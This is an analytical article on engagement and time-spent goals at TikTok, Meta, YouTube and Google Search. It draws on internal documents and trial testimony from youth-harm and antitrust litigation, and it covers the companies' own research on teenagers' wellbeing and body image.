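The phrase most often quoted against TikTok, "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant", comes from a September 2021 document called "Digital Wellbeing Product Strategy". The document became public in January 2026 as a heavily redacted exhibit in MDL 3047, the federal youth-harm litigation. In the list compiled by The Tech Oversight Project, the sentence continues "and our users need better tools" to understand and manage their use. "Digital Wellbeing Product Strategy" argues for improvements. It also says that the belief that TikTok was addictive was the biggest deterrent to using it, so better tools might have been good for business too.

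ABC News attributes the word "rampant" to a report by TikTank, an internal research group, so the word may have appeared in more than one document. It is a judgment by employees, not a measurement. Hawai‘i's complaint cites what appears to be the same strategy document, but the sentence defining the problem is blacked out, so outsiders can't estimate how many users the staff had in mind.

TikTok had results from a February 2020 survey in which more than 2,300 users rated their agreement with the statement "I spend too much time on TikTok". The average was 4.0 out of 5. That is strong agreement, but people can think they spend too long on something and still be able to stop. According to another document, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. TikTok's staff considered this a "strong indicator" that these teenagers were not getting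 enough sleep. The complaint does not specify whether the percentages cover a single night or a longer period, which would make a large difference.

The Nebraska Attorney General's *Released Excerpts from Internal TikTok Documents* includes harsher statements from employees. They attributed TikTok's success to "many coercive design tactics", such as endless scrolling, automatic play and constant notifications, wrote that the product had compulsive use "baked into it", and compared its psychological effect to a "slot machine". The page gives no dates or authors for these fragments, and some are only two words long. They are good evidence that people inside TikTok thought its design encouraged compulsion, but not that the company's leaders agreed.

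According to another excerpt, which both Nebraska and Kentucky used, compulsive use "correlates" with a list of problems that includes anxiety and loss of empathy, memory and analytical skills. This doesn't establish that compulsive use causes them, since anxious people may turn to TikTok more. The excerpts also don't show whether TikTok had studied its own users or summarized other people's research.

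A 2019 TikTok document noted that on most engagement measures, "the younger the user, the better the performance". But the 2021 strategy document described younger users as having "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". A 14-year-old who can't put the phone down raises both time spent and retention, but so does one who is simply enjoying the videos, so TikTok can't tell them apart by these metrics.

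### TikTok's reply

TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek said Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context" and called it "highly irresponsible" of news organizations to publish material under a court seal. He pointed to safeguards that TikTok had introduced voluntarily, including default screen-time limits, private accounts for users under 16, and family pairing, which lets parents control some of a child's settings. He also said TikTok proactively removes users it suspects are under 13. But according to Allyn and colleagues, the exposed pages include an internal document with instructions for moderators not to act on reports of underage users unless the account itself identified them as under 13.

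The objection about context is right about the 35 minutes, and it may be right about the attractiveness report, of which the public has seen only a few words. It is weaker on compulsive use, because the longer passage released in 2026 confirmed what the short quotation had suggested. TikTok itself had confirmed that "Algo 101", the source for the goals of retention and time spent, was genuine.

Most of the documents quoted here date from 2019 to 2022, and TikTok may have changed its weights and goals since then. TikTok offers a screen-time prompt and family pairing, but in its own test the prompt hardly reduced teenagers' use. According to Nebraska's attorney general, TikTok knew that family pairing was easy to get around or little used.

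## Time-spent goals at Facebook and Instagram

Documents from Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, contain targets for time spent, some with percentages and dates. Most became public through lawsuits by American states and the trials of 2026. TikTok's engineers also named time spent as a goal in "Algo 101", but the published passages give no target for it.

| Date | Goal or projection |
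|---|---|
| December 2015 | Time spent on the company's platforms to rise 12% over three years |
| December 2015 | Time spent on Instagram to rise 10% between 2016 and 2021 |
| November 2016 | "Total teen time spent" is the overall goal |
| First half of 2017 | Teenagers are the company's top priority |
| 2022 | "Milestones" for average daily use of Instagram: 40 minutes in 2023, 46 in 2026 |

The first two come from an email in which Zuckerberg listed goals for 2016. The Mississippi Attorney General (2024) quotes the 12% target, and Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does 'very little'* gives both. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* leaves out the target's three-year period, which makes the 12% sound like a target for 2016 alone.

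A 12% increase over three years is slightly less than 4% a year, which was not ambitious at the time. On an earnings call in July 2016, Facebook (2016) told investors that time spent per person had risen by double-digit percentages in a year across Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. The email matters mainly because it shows the chief executive setting a numerical goal for time spent.

By November 2016 the goal focused on teenagers. An internal email quoted in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* says the "overall goal" was still "total teen time spent", while some efforts, including Instagram, had narrower goals such as the total time of American teenagers. The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'* describes "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal, probably based on the same email, but the longer quotation in the complaint suggests that the goal covered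 the whole company.

According to another 2016 email, listed by The Tech Oversight Project, Zuckerberg had decided that teenagers were the "top priority for the company in H1 2017" (the first half of the year). Teenagers also mattered for their effect on other people's use. An employee wrote that year that engaging most of the teenagers in a school or area was "crucial to driving overall time spent in the same area".

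### Competing with TikTok

Instagram's leaders were still closely tracking time spent when TikTok began to take users' attention. A 2019 internal analysis attributed 40% of Instagram's year-over-year decline in time spent to TikTok, according to the legal news service MLex. The analysis came up in 2025 at trial in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case over Meta's ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp.

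Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, testified at the same trial. *Instagram Archive* (Feiner, 2025) quotes him as saying, "You're either growing, or you're slowly dying." Mosseri said Instagram had recovered thanks to better AI recommendations and Reels, its feed of short videos, although friends' posts now made up a smaller share of the app. Feiner also reports that in March 2020 Mosseri had warned staff that "time spent has dropped" and blamed both Instagram's own mistakes and its competitors.

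According to Duffy, Delouya and Miracle in *Takeaways*, Mosseri later wrote that Reels had pushed time spent to record levels and that he had a personal "stretch goal" of putting Instagram on course to overtake TikTok by that measure. In a 2022 performance review, he described his main goal as keeping Instagram culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens" (quoted in Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*).

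The milestones date from the same year. A rise from 40 to 46 minutes over three years is a 15% increase, more than the 12% goal Zuckerberg set in 2015.

Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a consultant on Instagram users' wellbeing from 2019 to 2021, testified in August 2026 that Meta had shipped many products, including Reels, without considering safety in their initial deployment. Brian Boland, a vice president who spent eleven years at the company, told a Los Angeles jury that it could have tuned its algorithm away from maximizing engagement but had not. Their testimony supports the claim that growth came first, but the published accounts of it don't cover how Reels ranked videos or which weights Instagram changed to compete with TikTok.

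### From a target to a ranked feed

A target for minutes cannot order anyone's feed by itself. It has to affect the ranking through people's decisions, in roughly this sequence:

1. Executives choose a company goal.
2. Managers turn it into targets for their teams.
3. Engineers look for changes that would help, such as a higher weight on predicted seconds of viewing.
4. They try each change on some users in an A/B test.
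5. Managers launch the changes that move the target figure without lowering other core metrics too much.

Most of the changes are tiny, so no single launch would look like an attempt to keep people scrolling. If each successful launch added 0.1% to time spent, about the effect Instagram's engineers have reported for single terms in their formula, getting from 40 minutes to 46 would take about 140 launches, or nearly one a week for three years.

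Meta's *H2/H1 2018 Youth Team Review*, an internal planning document that became public in 2026, shows several of these steps for teenagers on Facebook. The youth team had grown from 24 engineers to 66 in half a year. It had found three "levers" that raised teenagers' engagement and planned to use them in the first half of 2018. According to The Tech Oversight Project, two of them were demoting memes and boosting teenagers' posts in the News Feed. The team also planned to optimize Facebook's "ranking models for teens".

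It had also set up a "Youth Defense Team" to watch experiments across the company and flag any with a "negative teen impact". Despite its name, the team was probably looking for lost usage, because a separate "Youth Empathy" team was responsible for finding teenagers' bad experiences. If so, the team could flag a change to the feed simply because teenagers used Facebook less in the test.

Meta also measured time in its experiments. In an April 2017 email quoted by Maryland Matters, an employee described "researching time spent to find opportunities". Staff had compared users whose videos always played automatically with users whose videos never did. Auto-play raised total time for some people, but for others it only took time away from the rest of the app.

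| Link | What the documents show | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Executives to teams | In 2016 Instagram had a narrower goal for American teenagers' time | How executives divided the 12% goal among teams |
| Teams to ranking | The youth team found ranking changes that raised teenagers' engagement and planned to use them | That a time goal changed any particular weight |
| Tests to launches | Staff measured time spent in tests, and one team watched for effects on teenagers | That Meta launched or rejected a particular change to meet a time goal |
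| The 2022 milestones to the feed | Only the projected minutes | That engineers changed the ranking of Reels in order to reach them |

### How time becomes revenue

Meta makes almost all its money from advertising, and its finance chief, Susan Li, linked that revenue under oath to users and engagement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also cites an email in which the finance chief asked for updates on goals related to teenagers, including one for millions of teenage users.

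The connection with time is easier to see in a simple formula:

revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Tennessee argues in its complaint that if someone uses Instagram for five hours a day instead of one, Meta can show that person roughly five times as many ads. The state adds that longer use also gives Meta more data for targeting those ads.

But the other terms may not stay constant. If extra minutes raised use by 10% and the average price of an ad fell by 12%, revenue would drop by about 3%. In August 2026 a Meta executive made a similar argument to a Tennessee jury, testifying that Instagram does not optimize for time spent because doing so would make its ads less lucrative (MLex, 2026). Zuckerberg had also told colleagues that Instagram earned less "revenue per time spent" than Facebook, in an email published as *Mark Zuckerberg: Facebook's strategy tax*.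 Because some minutes earn Meta more than others, it has a reason to seek more valuable minutes as well as more minutes. It still has a reason to care about time spent, which is consistent with Li's testimony about engagement.

### Why Meta wanted teenagers

Zuckerberg testified that teenagers account for less than 1% of advertising revenue. "Most teens don't have disposable income," he explained (quoted in Duffy et al.). Meta's documents from 2018 contain a longer-term reason for wanting teenage users.

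The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) quotes a November 2018 report titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones are the Best Ones and Other Learnings", which advised, "You want to bring people to your service young and early." According to slides dated December 13, 2018, people who joined Facebook at 11, below the minimum age of 13, had almost four times the long-term retention of people who joined at 20. The slides are reproduced in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (2026), a statement to a Senate subcommittee by one of the lawyers suing Meta. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) dates them to 2020, but the exhibit bears the 2018 date.

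The comparison doesn't prove that joining young makes people stay. Someone who joins Facebook at 20, years after most of their friends, may never have been very interested in it, while an 11-year-old who lies about their age to get an account is probably unusually keen. Meta still concluded that to "win big with teens" it had to "bring them in as tweens".

Zuckerberg said that plaintiffs had misconstrued the document and that it might refer to services built for children under 13. Meta launched one, Messenger Kids, in December 2017. But the youth team's review lists "finding a plan for letting tweens use Facebook Blue", the main Facebook app, and defines tweens as children aged 10 to 13. The team may have had a legal way to do this in mind, but its ambitions went beyond a separate app for children.

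Slides from September 6, 2018 put the "lifetime value of a 13 y/o teen" at roughly $270. The published excerpts don't explain the calculation, but a simplified version shows why retention matters so much to it. If a user brings in m dollars a year and has a chance s of staying from each year to the next, the expected total is

lifetime value = m + ms + ms² + … = m / (1 − s)

If a user brought in $27 a year and had a 90% chance of staying each year (both figures are invented), the expected lifetime revenue would be $270. Raising yearly revenue by 12% would increase that to about $302, while raising the chance of staying to 95% would double it to $540. A teenager who buys nothing now can therefore be worth attracting if people who join young stay longer.

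Tennessee alleges that Meta publicly denied placing a monetary value on young people's use of its platforms. These slides would contradict such a denial.

### Zuckerberg's testimony

On February 18, 2026, Zuckerberg testified at the trial of the first Los Angeles case, brought by a woman named Kaley, now 20. When the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked about the time goals, Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company had set such goals "earlier on". He said that "at some point" he decided he did not want teams to have "specific goals around time", and that they focused on "utility and value instead" (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, 2026).

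He gave a similar account in a deposition recorded in 2025, which a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026. He agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said the company had focused on other metrics since "sometime during 2017", according to Lee's *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (2026).

Zuckerberg denied that the milestones were goals, calling them results the company would "expect to see" if it did its work well. He described time spent as a proxy for whether people found Instagram valuable, and as one of the few ways to measure progress against competitors such as TikTok. He explained Mosseri's stretch goal the same way. When Lanier showed him documents about increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, he said he did not remember the context. The Daily Compass' *Social media on trial* reports that he also said he did not know how his instructions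 had become official goals, though fuller accounts of the testimony do not include this.

Zuckerberg mainly argued that people will do something more if it is valuable to them. He distinguished this from asking a team to get people to spend a certain amount of time. Lanier asked whether people also do something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that" (also reported in Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). He conceded that it could be true but did not think it applied to Instagram.

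Zuckerberg also disputed that Meta earns more by getting people to spend as much time as possible on its apps. He said he didn't care about the next quarter, and that it was bad for the company in the long run if people used its apps in ways they were unhappy with. He had made a similar point in the 2025 antitrust case. According to TechYes' *Meta doesn't 'optimize directly' for time spent on its platform*, he said he didn't want a team to launch a version of the algorithm just because people spent 20 more seconds in the app.

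### Testing his account

The older documents support Zuckerberg's timeline fairly well. Facebook adopted meaningful social interactions as its News Feed goal in November 2017, which fits a change "sometime during 2017". The youth team's goals for the second half of that year were about weekly users and sharing, not minutes spent. Luciano-Adams reports that most of the documents focusing on time spent date from 2017 or 2018, so Meta may have needed some months to stop using the old goals.

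The documents from 2022 are harder for him to explain. A company can forecast time spent without ordering anyone to increase it. Whether a figure is a forecast or a goal depends on what happens when the company falls short of it, and the published excerpts don't show whether anyone's pay or plans depended on reaching 46 minutes. Mosseri's performance review is stronger evidence of a goal than the milestones are, because it measures his main goal by time, and he used the word "goal" about passing TikTok. Time can also be a proxy for value and still be a goal, since most company goals are proxies.

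Instagram's launch decisions are better evidence for Zuckerberg, since its engineers launched the "See more" term even though it lowered time in the feed.

In 2024 Zuckerberg told Congress, "I don't give our Instagram team goals around increasing the amount of time" people spend. The emails from 2015 and 2016 do not contradict this, because he was speaking in the present tense. Mosseri's 2022 goals come much closer to contradicting it, although Zuckerberg could reply that Mosseri had set them for himself. The answer was at best misleading, since a listener would not have guessed that the head of Instagram had recently measured his own success by time spent. Reporters summarized an earlier statement by Zuckerberg to Congress as a denial that increasing time had *ever* been a company goal. That denial was false, because his own email had set such a goal, and he later admitted it under oath.

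In 2021 a senator asked Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, whether its business model involved keeping more people on its services for longer. She answered that this was "not actually how we build our products". That answer is difficult to defend for Instagram, given Mosseri's review the following year.

Even if people always use valuable things more, heavy use does not show that something is valuable, because compulsion also increases use. Zuckerberg himself had distinguished value from use in January 2018, when he predicted that a better News Feed would reduce time spent.

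Some internal evidence supports his claim that unhappy use is bad for business. According to a 2023 Instagram presentation cited by the federal court, teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. In the same research, 56% of the teenagers surveyed found it hard to manage their time on social media. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to reduce compulsive use, and reason to know that time spent was a poor measure of value for many of its young users.

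### Sessions instead of minutes

Some employees had doubts about the metrics that replaced time spent, such as the number of sessions, or visits to the app. These doubts apply even if Zuckerberg's account is entirely right. One employee wrote that some users were clearly addicted and worried that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". Instagram's engineers still rely on the number of sessions when they decide what to launch.

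Time spent equals the number of sessions multiplied by their average length, so it can rise without a goal for minutes. If Juan opens Instagram ten times a day for four minutes each time, he spends 40 minutes there. If the ranking leads him to open it twelve times and each visit stays the same length, he spends 48. A 2020 presentation by Instagram's growth analysts, quoted in Tennessee's complaint, says that American teenagers spent longer on the app than adults because they tended to have more sessions a day. The analysts thought this might be because teenagers were more sensitive to notifications. Another internal analysis suggested using teenagers' "higher tolerance for notifications to push retention and engagement".

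In the September 2020 chat that included "IG is a drug", an employee blamed "top down directives" for pushing everything toward "making sure people keep coming back for more". This complaint describes a retention goal more than a time-spent goal. As late as 2024, an internal document described acquiring new teenage users as "mission critical to the success of Instagram", according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025).

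The clearest statement about the ranking itself comes from a staff chat on October 24, 2023, the day dozens of states sued Meta. One employee wrote that the "core algo" was "literally just mathematically optimizing for vpvs and sessions" for teenagers, as for everyone else. VPVs, or viewport views, count the items that appear on a user's screen. The remark supports Zuckerberg's claim that time was no longer the target, but it fits his phrase "utility and value" much less well, because views and sessions both measure use.

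The employee was writing in a chat and may have simplified. Instagram's published formula also contains predictions of likes, shares and seconds of viewing. But the employee was describing what the whole formula was tuned to achieve, and colleagues in the excerpt didn't correct the description. They complained instead about the company's response, and one remarked that nobody had asked Meta to build "30 tools".

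Meta's public defense relies heavily on such tools. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists prompts for teenagers to take time away from its apps, daily limits they can set, and Teen Accounts, which let parents set limits too. These may help a teenager who uses them, but they don't change the ranking objective. The employees in the chat thought Meta was "doing cartwheels" to avoid changing the algorithm for teenagers, and believed it could make the change "at very little topline cost".

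## Watch time on YouTube and query counts in Google Search

Most of Meta's time goals became public through lawsuits, but YouTube, which Google owns, announced its own. In an August 2012 post called *YouTube Now*, YouTube explained that it was promoting videos for their watch time, the minutes people spend viewing, instead of for clicks. Its suggestions had been designed to drive views, and a view counted the same even if the viewer left after ten seconds. This rewarded anyone who could attract a click, for example with what the post called "cleavage thumbnails."

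YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and its search ranking later that year. In both cases YouTube reported "less clicking, more watching".

Under the new objective, YouTube wanted to increase viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Some creators had shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, but YouTube told them this wouldn't help because it was optimizing for longer viewing sessions. Padding a video wouldn't necessarily help either, since viewers leave when they get bored.

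YouTube did not publish a formula, but an invented example shows how much the choice of metric matters. Juan, the user from earlier examples, has a dripping tap and opens YouTube.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes on this video | Minutes afterwards | Expected minutes on this video | Expected minutes in the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 20% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
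| Tap repair guide | 10% | 4 | 0 | **0.40** | 0.40 |
| First part of a drama | 8% | 3 | 15 | 0.24 | **1.44** |

The misleading thumbnail ranks first by clicks, the repair guide by minutes on the video, and the drama by minutes in the session. The guide may well be the most useful of the three, but Juan stops watching once he knows how to fix the tap, and a session metric scores that the same as leaving out of boredom.

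YouTube said it made the change partly because households watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube a lot of room to grow. It also said that more viewing would bring creators more revenue and was a signal that people were "happier with the content they've found". Zuckerberg has defended time spent as a sign of value in much the same way, and both arguments have the same weakness.

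### A billion hours a day

YouTube set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016 and reached it that October. The best-known account of the goal comes from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, in John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters* (2018).

The goal was ambitious. In August 2012, people were watching a little over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day. YouTube later said watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. At that rate, daily watch time would have reached only about 780 million hours by the end of 2016.

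The link between a time goal and ranking is much clearer for YouTube than for Meta, where the link to feed weights is partly an inference. YouTube said that it ranked videos for watch time and used the same measure to judge experiments, and it then adopted a company goal in that unit. A change that kept people watching would therefore look good at every level. Goodrow described one exception, in which YouTube stopped recommending some trashy, tabloid-style videos and accepted a loss of about half a percent of watch time, which later reversed.

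Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on the recommendations, was more critical. He told The Guardian in 2018 that watch time was the priority and everything else was considered a distraction. Google had dismissed him in 2013, citing his performance, but he believed it was because he had pushed for changes. YouTube's own posts support his claim that watch time was the priority, but the claim that managers disregarded other aims depends more on his word. His inside knowledge also ends in 2013, before YouTube had made much use of viewer surveys.

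YouTube added those surveys because watch time alone did not show whether people were glad they had watched. Goodrow explained in a September 2021 company blog post that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime". It then trains a model to predict how other viewers would rate videos. The company now says that no single metric decides how a video does. According to OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most* (2026), which summarizes a YouTube broadcast from September 2026, the system combines watch time with click-through rate, likes, dislikes, comments and surveys, and weighs them differently for each person and device.

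Using viewers' ratings is an improvement on counting minutes, because a video that people watch to the end and regret can now lose points. But a rating of one video doesn't measure the effect of watching many in an evening. For example, Juan might give five stars to each of the twelve videos that kept him up until two in the morning.

### What YouTube's staff wrote about wellbeing

Internal documents show that YouTube's employees knew about this problem. Google's exhibits in MDL 3047, the federal youth-harm litigation, became partly public in January 2026, and The Tech Oversight Project has listed them with short quotations.

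In a February 2018 presentation, employees concluded that autoplay, the feature that starts another video when one ends, "could be potentially disrupting sleep patterns". They thought that disabling or limiting it at night could result in "sleep savings". The published summary includes no estimate of how much sleep anyone lost.

A literature review from that April uses harsher language. It compares short videos to a "quick fix" of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward, and says that "YT is built with the intention of being addictive". That line begins "Researchers feel that", so it reports an opinion and is not an admission by YouTube.

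By 2019 employees had listed three concerns that disproportionately affected users aged 13 to 24: habitual heavy use, late-night use and unintentional use, all of which add to watch time.

YouTube's main response was a set of tools, such as reminders to take a break or go to bed. A September 2021 presentation on autoplay and digital wellbeing, with editors' comments, shows how little the staff knew about whether the tools worked. The reminders were available only in the phone apps, and users had to go into the settings to find most of the wellbeing tools. Someone asked, "How many people actually use them?" Someone also replied "Current answer – we're not?" to the question of how YouTube was measuring wellbeing.

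Given the question mark, the writer may have been checking with colleagues rather than reporting a settled fact. Goodrow's post about star ratings appeared the same month, so YouTube was measuring something besides watch time. But it could have measured viewers' satisfaction with a video without measuring their wellbeing.

The clearest description of the problem is in a draft about teenagers who use YouTube without parental supervision. Its authors named the "two biggest challenges" for their wellbeing:

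- recommendations of low-quality content that can "convey & normalize unhealthy beliefs or behaviors"
- "prolonged unintentional use" that takes time away from friends or sleep

They wrote that these concerns were "loudest" for short videos, because they lack depth and come in an endless feed. They also admitted not knowing whether the break and bedtime reminders worked, adding that they "haven't looked too deeply". The draft connects the harm to the recommendations themselves, though it is undated and may not represent a position YouTube's leaders approved.

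In a February 2023 email, YouTube staff wrote that Shorts, the company's feed of short videos, was "our big thing for teen appeal". They had also set "teen-specific fun, engagement, and responsibility OKRs" ("objectives and key results", the targets Google uses to manage its teams). The email is good evidence that YouTube had engagement targets for teenagers, but it also had responsibility targets, and the published quotation doesn't include the numbers or show which target took priority. If the undated draft was written earlier, YouTube was trying to attract teenagers with the format that most worried its own staff.

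At the first Los Angeles trial in 2026, the core argument against Google and Meta was that they had deliberately designed their products to hook young people. According to The Markup, the companies have argued in court that they are making editorial decisions that the First Amendment permits. That argument concerns whether the law can apply to the design, so it could succeed even if the design does harm. YouTube spokesman José Castañeda complained about "cherry-picked" evidence in response to a different slide, on how long underage users' accounts stayed up before YouTube detected them. He said the company uses more than one tool to find such accounts and acts whenever it finds one. His response doesn't address the documents on autoplay or unintentional use. YouTube's better defense on those is that it no longer ranks by watch time alone and that its staff were looking for remedies.

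### The pressure for more searches

Google Search has a similar problem with query counts. Someone who finds the right answer immediately doesn't need to search again, so a better search engine can receive fewer queries. Google executives argued about this in 2019, and their emails became public in 2023 at the trial of the US government's antitrust suit over Google's dominance in search. Unlike most of the YouTube material, several of these emails are available as nearly complete exhibits.

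Google planned to increase commercial queries, such as searches for products, by 2% in 2019. Shashi Thakur, an engineering leader in search, objected to promising a precise figure. He compared the search engine to a shopping mall in which each store is a task and each product a customer looks at is a query. His team wanted people to come back to the mall often but find what they needed quickly in each store. "We cannot finely optimize for queries unless we abandon work on efficient journeys," he wrote. He expected efficient searching to reduce queries at first but increase them in the long term, as people came to rely on Google for more things.

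Nick Fox, the head of product for search, explained why the advertising team was frustrated. If Google were a factory, he wrote, the ads team would control the price of each widget and the search team would control the quantity. The ads team thought that it was doing all it could on price and that the search team was doing too little on quantity. Fox did not want to copy the ads team's approach, which he said had produced strong revenue growth but also "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries".

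The 2% figure soon disappeared from the company-wide version of the goal. Thakur said a colleague had asked for it to be removed because she feared a leak would create expectations among investors. By April, the goal was stated as growth in commercial *visits*, according to slides that the U.S. Department of Justice posted with the number blacked out.

On February 5, 2019, the ads executive Jerry Dischler declared a "code yellow", Google's term for a problem that needs urgent attention, because search revenue was falling behind. One of three causes he listed was that query growth was "significantly behind forecast". Ben Gomes, then head of search, replied to Fox and Thakur the next morning in *Re: Getting ridiculous* (2019). He agreed that "we are getting too close to the money" and worried that "growth is all we are thinking about". He was willing to help investigate lost queries but not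 lost revenue. In November 2018, though, he had told the same colleagues that growth was right, but that Google should translate it into a benefit for users first, to avoid long-term damage from things like excessive notifications.

The code yellow ended after seven weeks, when Google met its revenue target. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, credited "heroic RPM engineering", meaning work to raise revenue per thousand queries. He told Gomes that the number of queries was still too low and that the annual plan would need "drastic steps on the query side".

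### How worse results can produce more queries

Gomes drafted an angry reply, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2023) dates to March 23. He wrote that it would be easy to raise the count for a while "in user negative ways". According to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), his examples were turning off spelling correction and ranking improvements, and placing suggested refinements all over the page, and he added that the easy ways were "almost all bad".

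A simple formula shows why they would work:

queries = number of needs × queries per need

A need is one thing that someone wants to find out. The search team can increase the total number of queries by giving people reasons to use Google for more needs, or by making each need take more queries. The following numbers are invented.

| Version of the search engine | Needs per day | Queries per need | Total queries |
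|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1,800 |
| No spelling correction, first weeks | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| No spelling correction, after some people leave | 850 | 2.0 | 1,700 |
| Better ranking, first weeks | 1,000 | 1.7 | 1,700 |
| Better ranking, after people use it for more things | 1,100 | 1.7 | 1,870 |

In a two-week A/B test, removing spelling correction looks like an 11% gain and better ranking looks like a loss of almost 6%. The order reverses later, but by then Google might have launched the wrong version. A fall to 1,700 queries could also mean that people are finding answers faster or giving up on Google.

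Gomes warned that queries would have "a subtly bad effect as a launch metric" even if Google decided "not to do the bad things". Even if engineers proposed only changes they meant as improvements, the metric would favor those that happened to make people search again. Watch time can cause the same problem on YouTube if a repair guide ranks lower because viewers stop watching once it solves their problem.

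Google then adopted another metric, the semantic user need (SUN), which groups similar queries from one visit. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Gomes agreed that a search for "costume" followed by one for "Halloween costume" would count as two queries but one SUN. The Star reports that he and Raghavan met and agreed on the change, but Gomes testified that he didn't know whether it happened in a meeting or some other way.

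The SUN removes the reward for making people repeat their queries. In the table it corresponds to the number of needs, so turning off spelling correction would not raise it. It would not fall in the first weeks either, because people would still have the same 1,000 needs. Like a query count, it measures use, and it falls only after people start to leave.

### Whether Google made Search worse

No exhibit shows that Google carried out any of the measures Gomes listed. He never sent the draft to Raghavan, and he testified that he was describing "things that we would never do". He said he had written it in a moment of annoyance. He also denied that the two teams had different incentives, saying that advertising also depends on keeping users in the long run. But he agreed under questioning that more queries mean more revenue.

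The pressure continued after the code yellow. In May 2019 Dischler asked colleagues whether to reconsider rolling back a change to Google's Chrome browser, or whether there were "very scrappy tactical tweaks" that they knew would increase queries. Search Engine Roundtable reproduces his suggestions, which included more space around the search box on Chrome's new-tab page and "other ranking tweaks" that Google could launch quickly. In emails that the U.S. Department of Justice posted, Anil Sabharwal, who worked on Chrome, warned that a rollback would have a "high cost". He also hoped that better suggestions in the browser's address bar would bring in more queries, a kind of growth that helps users. Dischler's email shows that an advertising executive wanted changes chosen for their effect on query numbers, but not that anyone made search results worse.

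Google spokesman Peter Schottenfels replied that the company's ads systems do not affect the unpaid results, "or … the ads we show for a query". His reply does not address the broader question in the emails of whether a target for queries affects which changes the search team launches. It could do so even if advertisers have no influence on the ranking.

The writer Ed Zitron went much further in 2024, arguing that Raghavan's pursuit of growth had ruined the search engine. Raghavan replaced Gomes as head of search in 2020, which made the theory attractive, but Zitron himself called his explanation a hypothesis in Where's Your Ed At's *Requiem for Raghavan* and wrote that it was "not clear what was done" about the shortage of queries. Google told Search Engine Roundtable that his claim about its March 2019 ranking update was "baseless speculation".

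## Meta's internal research on harm to teenagers

Meta also employed researchers to study how its apps affected users. Haugen's disclosures contained 19 internal studies of teenagers' mental and physical health, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), and the lawsuits have since revealed others. Many of the newer figures come from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the school districts' brief that became public in late 2025. It quotes selectively, but it gives many of the sample sizes and cites sworn testimony from some of the researchers.

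Most of the studies were surveys. A survey can measure how many teenagers say Instagram makes them feel worse, but people can be wrong about what causes their moods. To measure the effect of using an app, researchers have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, preferably by choosing at random who stops. To measure the effect of ranking, they would have to change the feed for some users and leave the rest of the app alone. None of the studies in the table did that, although the one from 2023–24 recorded what Instagram showed each teenager.

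| Date | People studied | What researchers asked or measured | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | Whether Instagram made them feel worse, and whether bad feelings had started there | Self-reported experience |
| 2019 | 22,410 users | Whether Instagram made existing problems worse | Self-reported experience |
| 2020 | People who stopped using Facebook for a week | Depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison | The effect of using Facebook in general |
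| 2021 | Instagram users aged 13 to 15 | Bad experiences during one week | Self-reported experience |
| 2023 | Teenage Instagram users | Difficulty managing time on social media | Self-reported experience |
| 2023 | 4,000 American teenagers | Awareness of their own use and control over it | Self-reported experience |
| 2023–24 | 1,149 teenagers | Feelings about their bodies, and the posts Instagram showed them | A link between feed and feelings, without showing which caused the other |

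### Body image

The best-known result is a line from a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal (2021), which published it from Haugen's files, explained that it summarized research about girls who experienced such issues, so the figure is a share of those girls, not of all girls on Instagram. A March 2020 slide is more ambiguous. It says that 32% of teenage girls reported that "when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse", which could mean 32% of all the girls surveyed or 32% of those who had felt bad.

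In the study of 2,503 teenagers, researchers asked those who had experienced a bad feeling whether it had started on Instagram. The share who said it had was 41% among those who had felt unattractive, 39% among those who had felt they needed to create a perfect image, 21% among those who had felt lonely, 10% among those who had felt sad or depressed and 6% among those who had wanted to kill themselves. The study's author confirmed these figures under oath. The wide range suggests that teenagers were not blaming Instagram for everything, but they may not have known where a feeling began.

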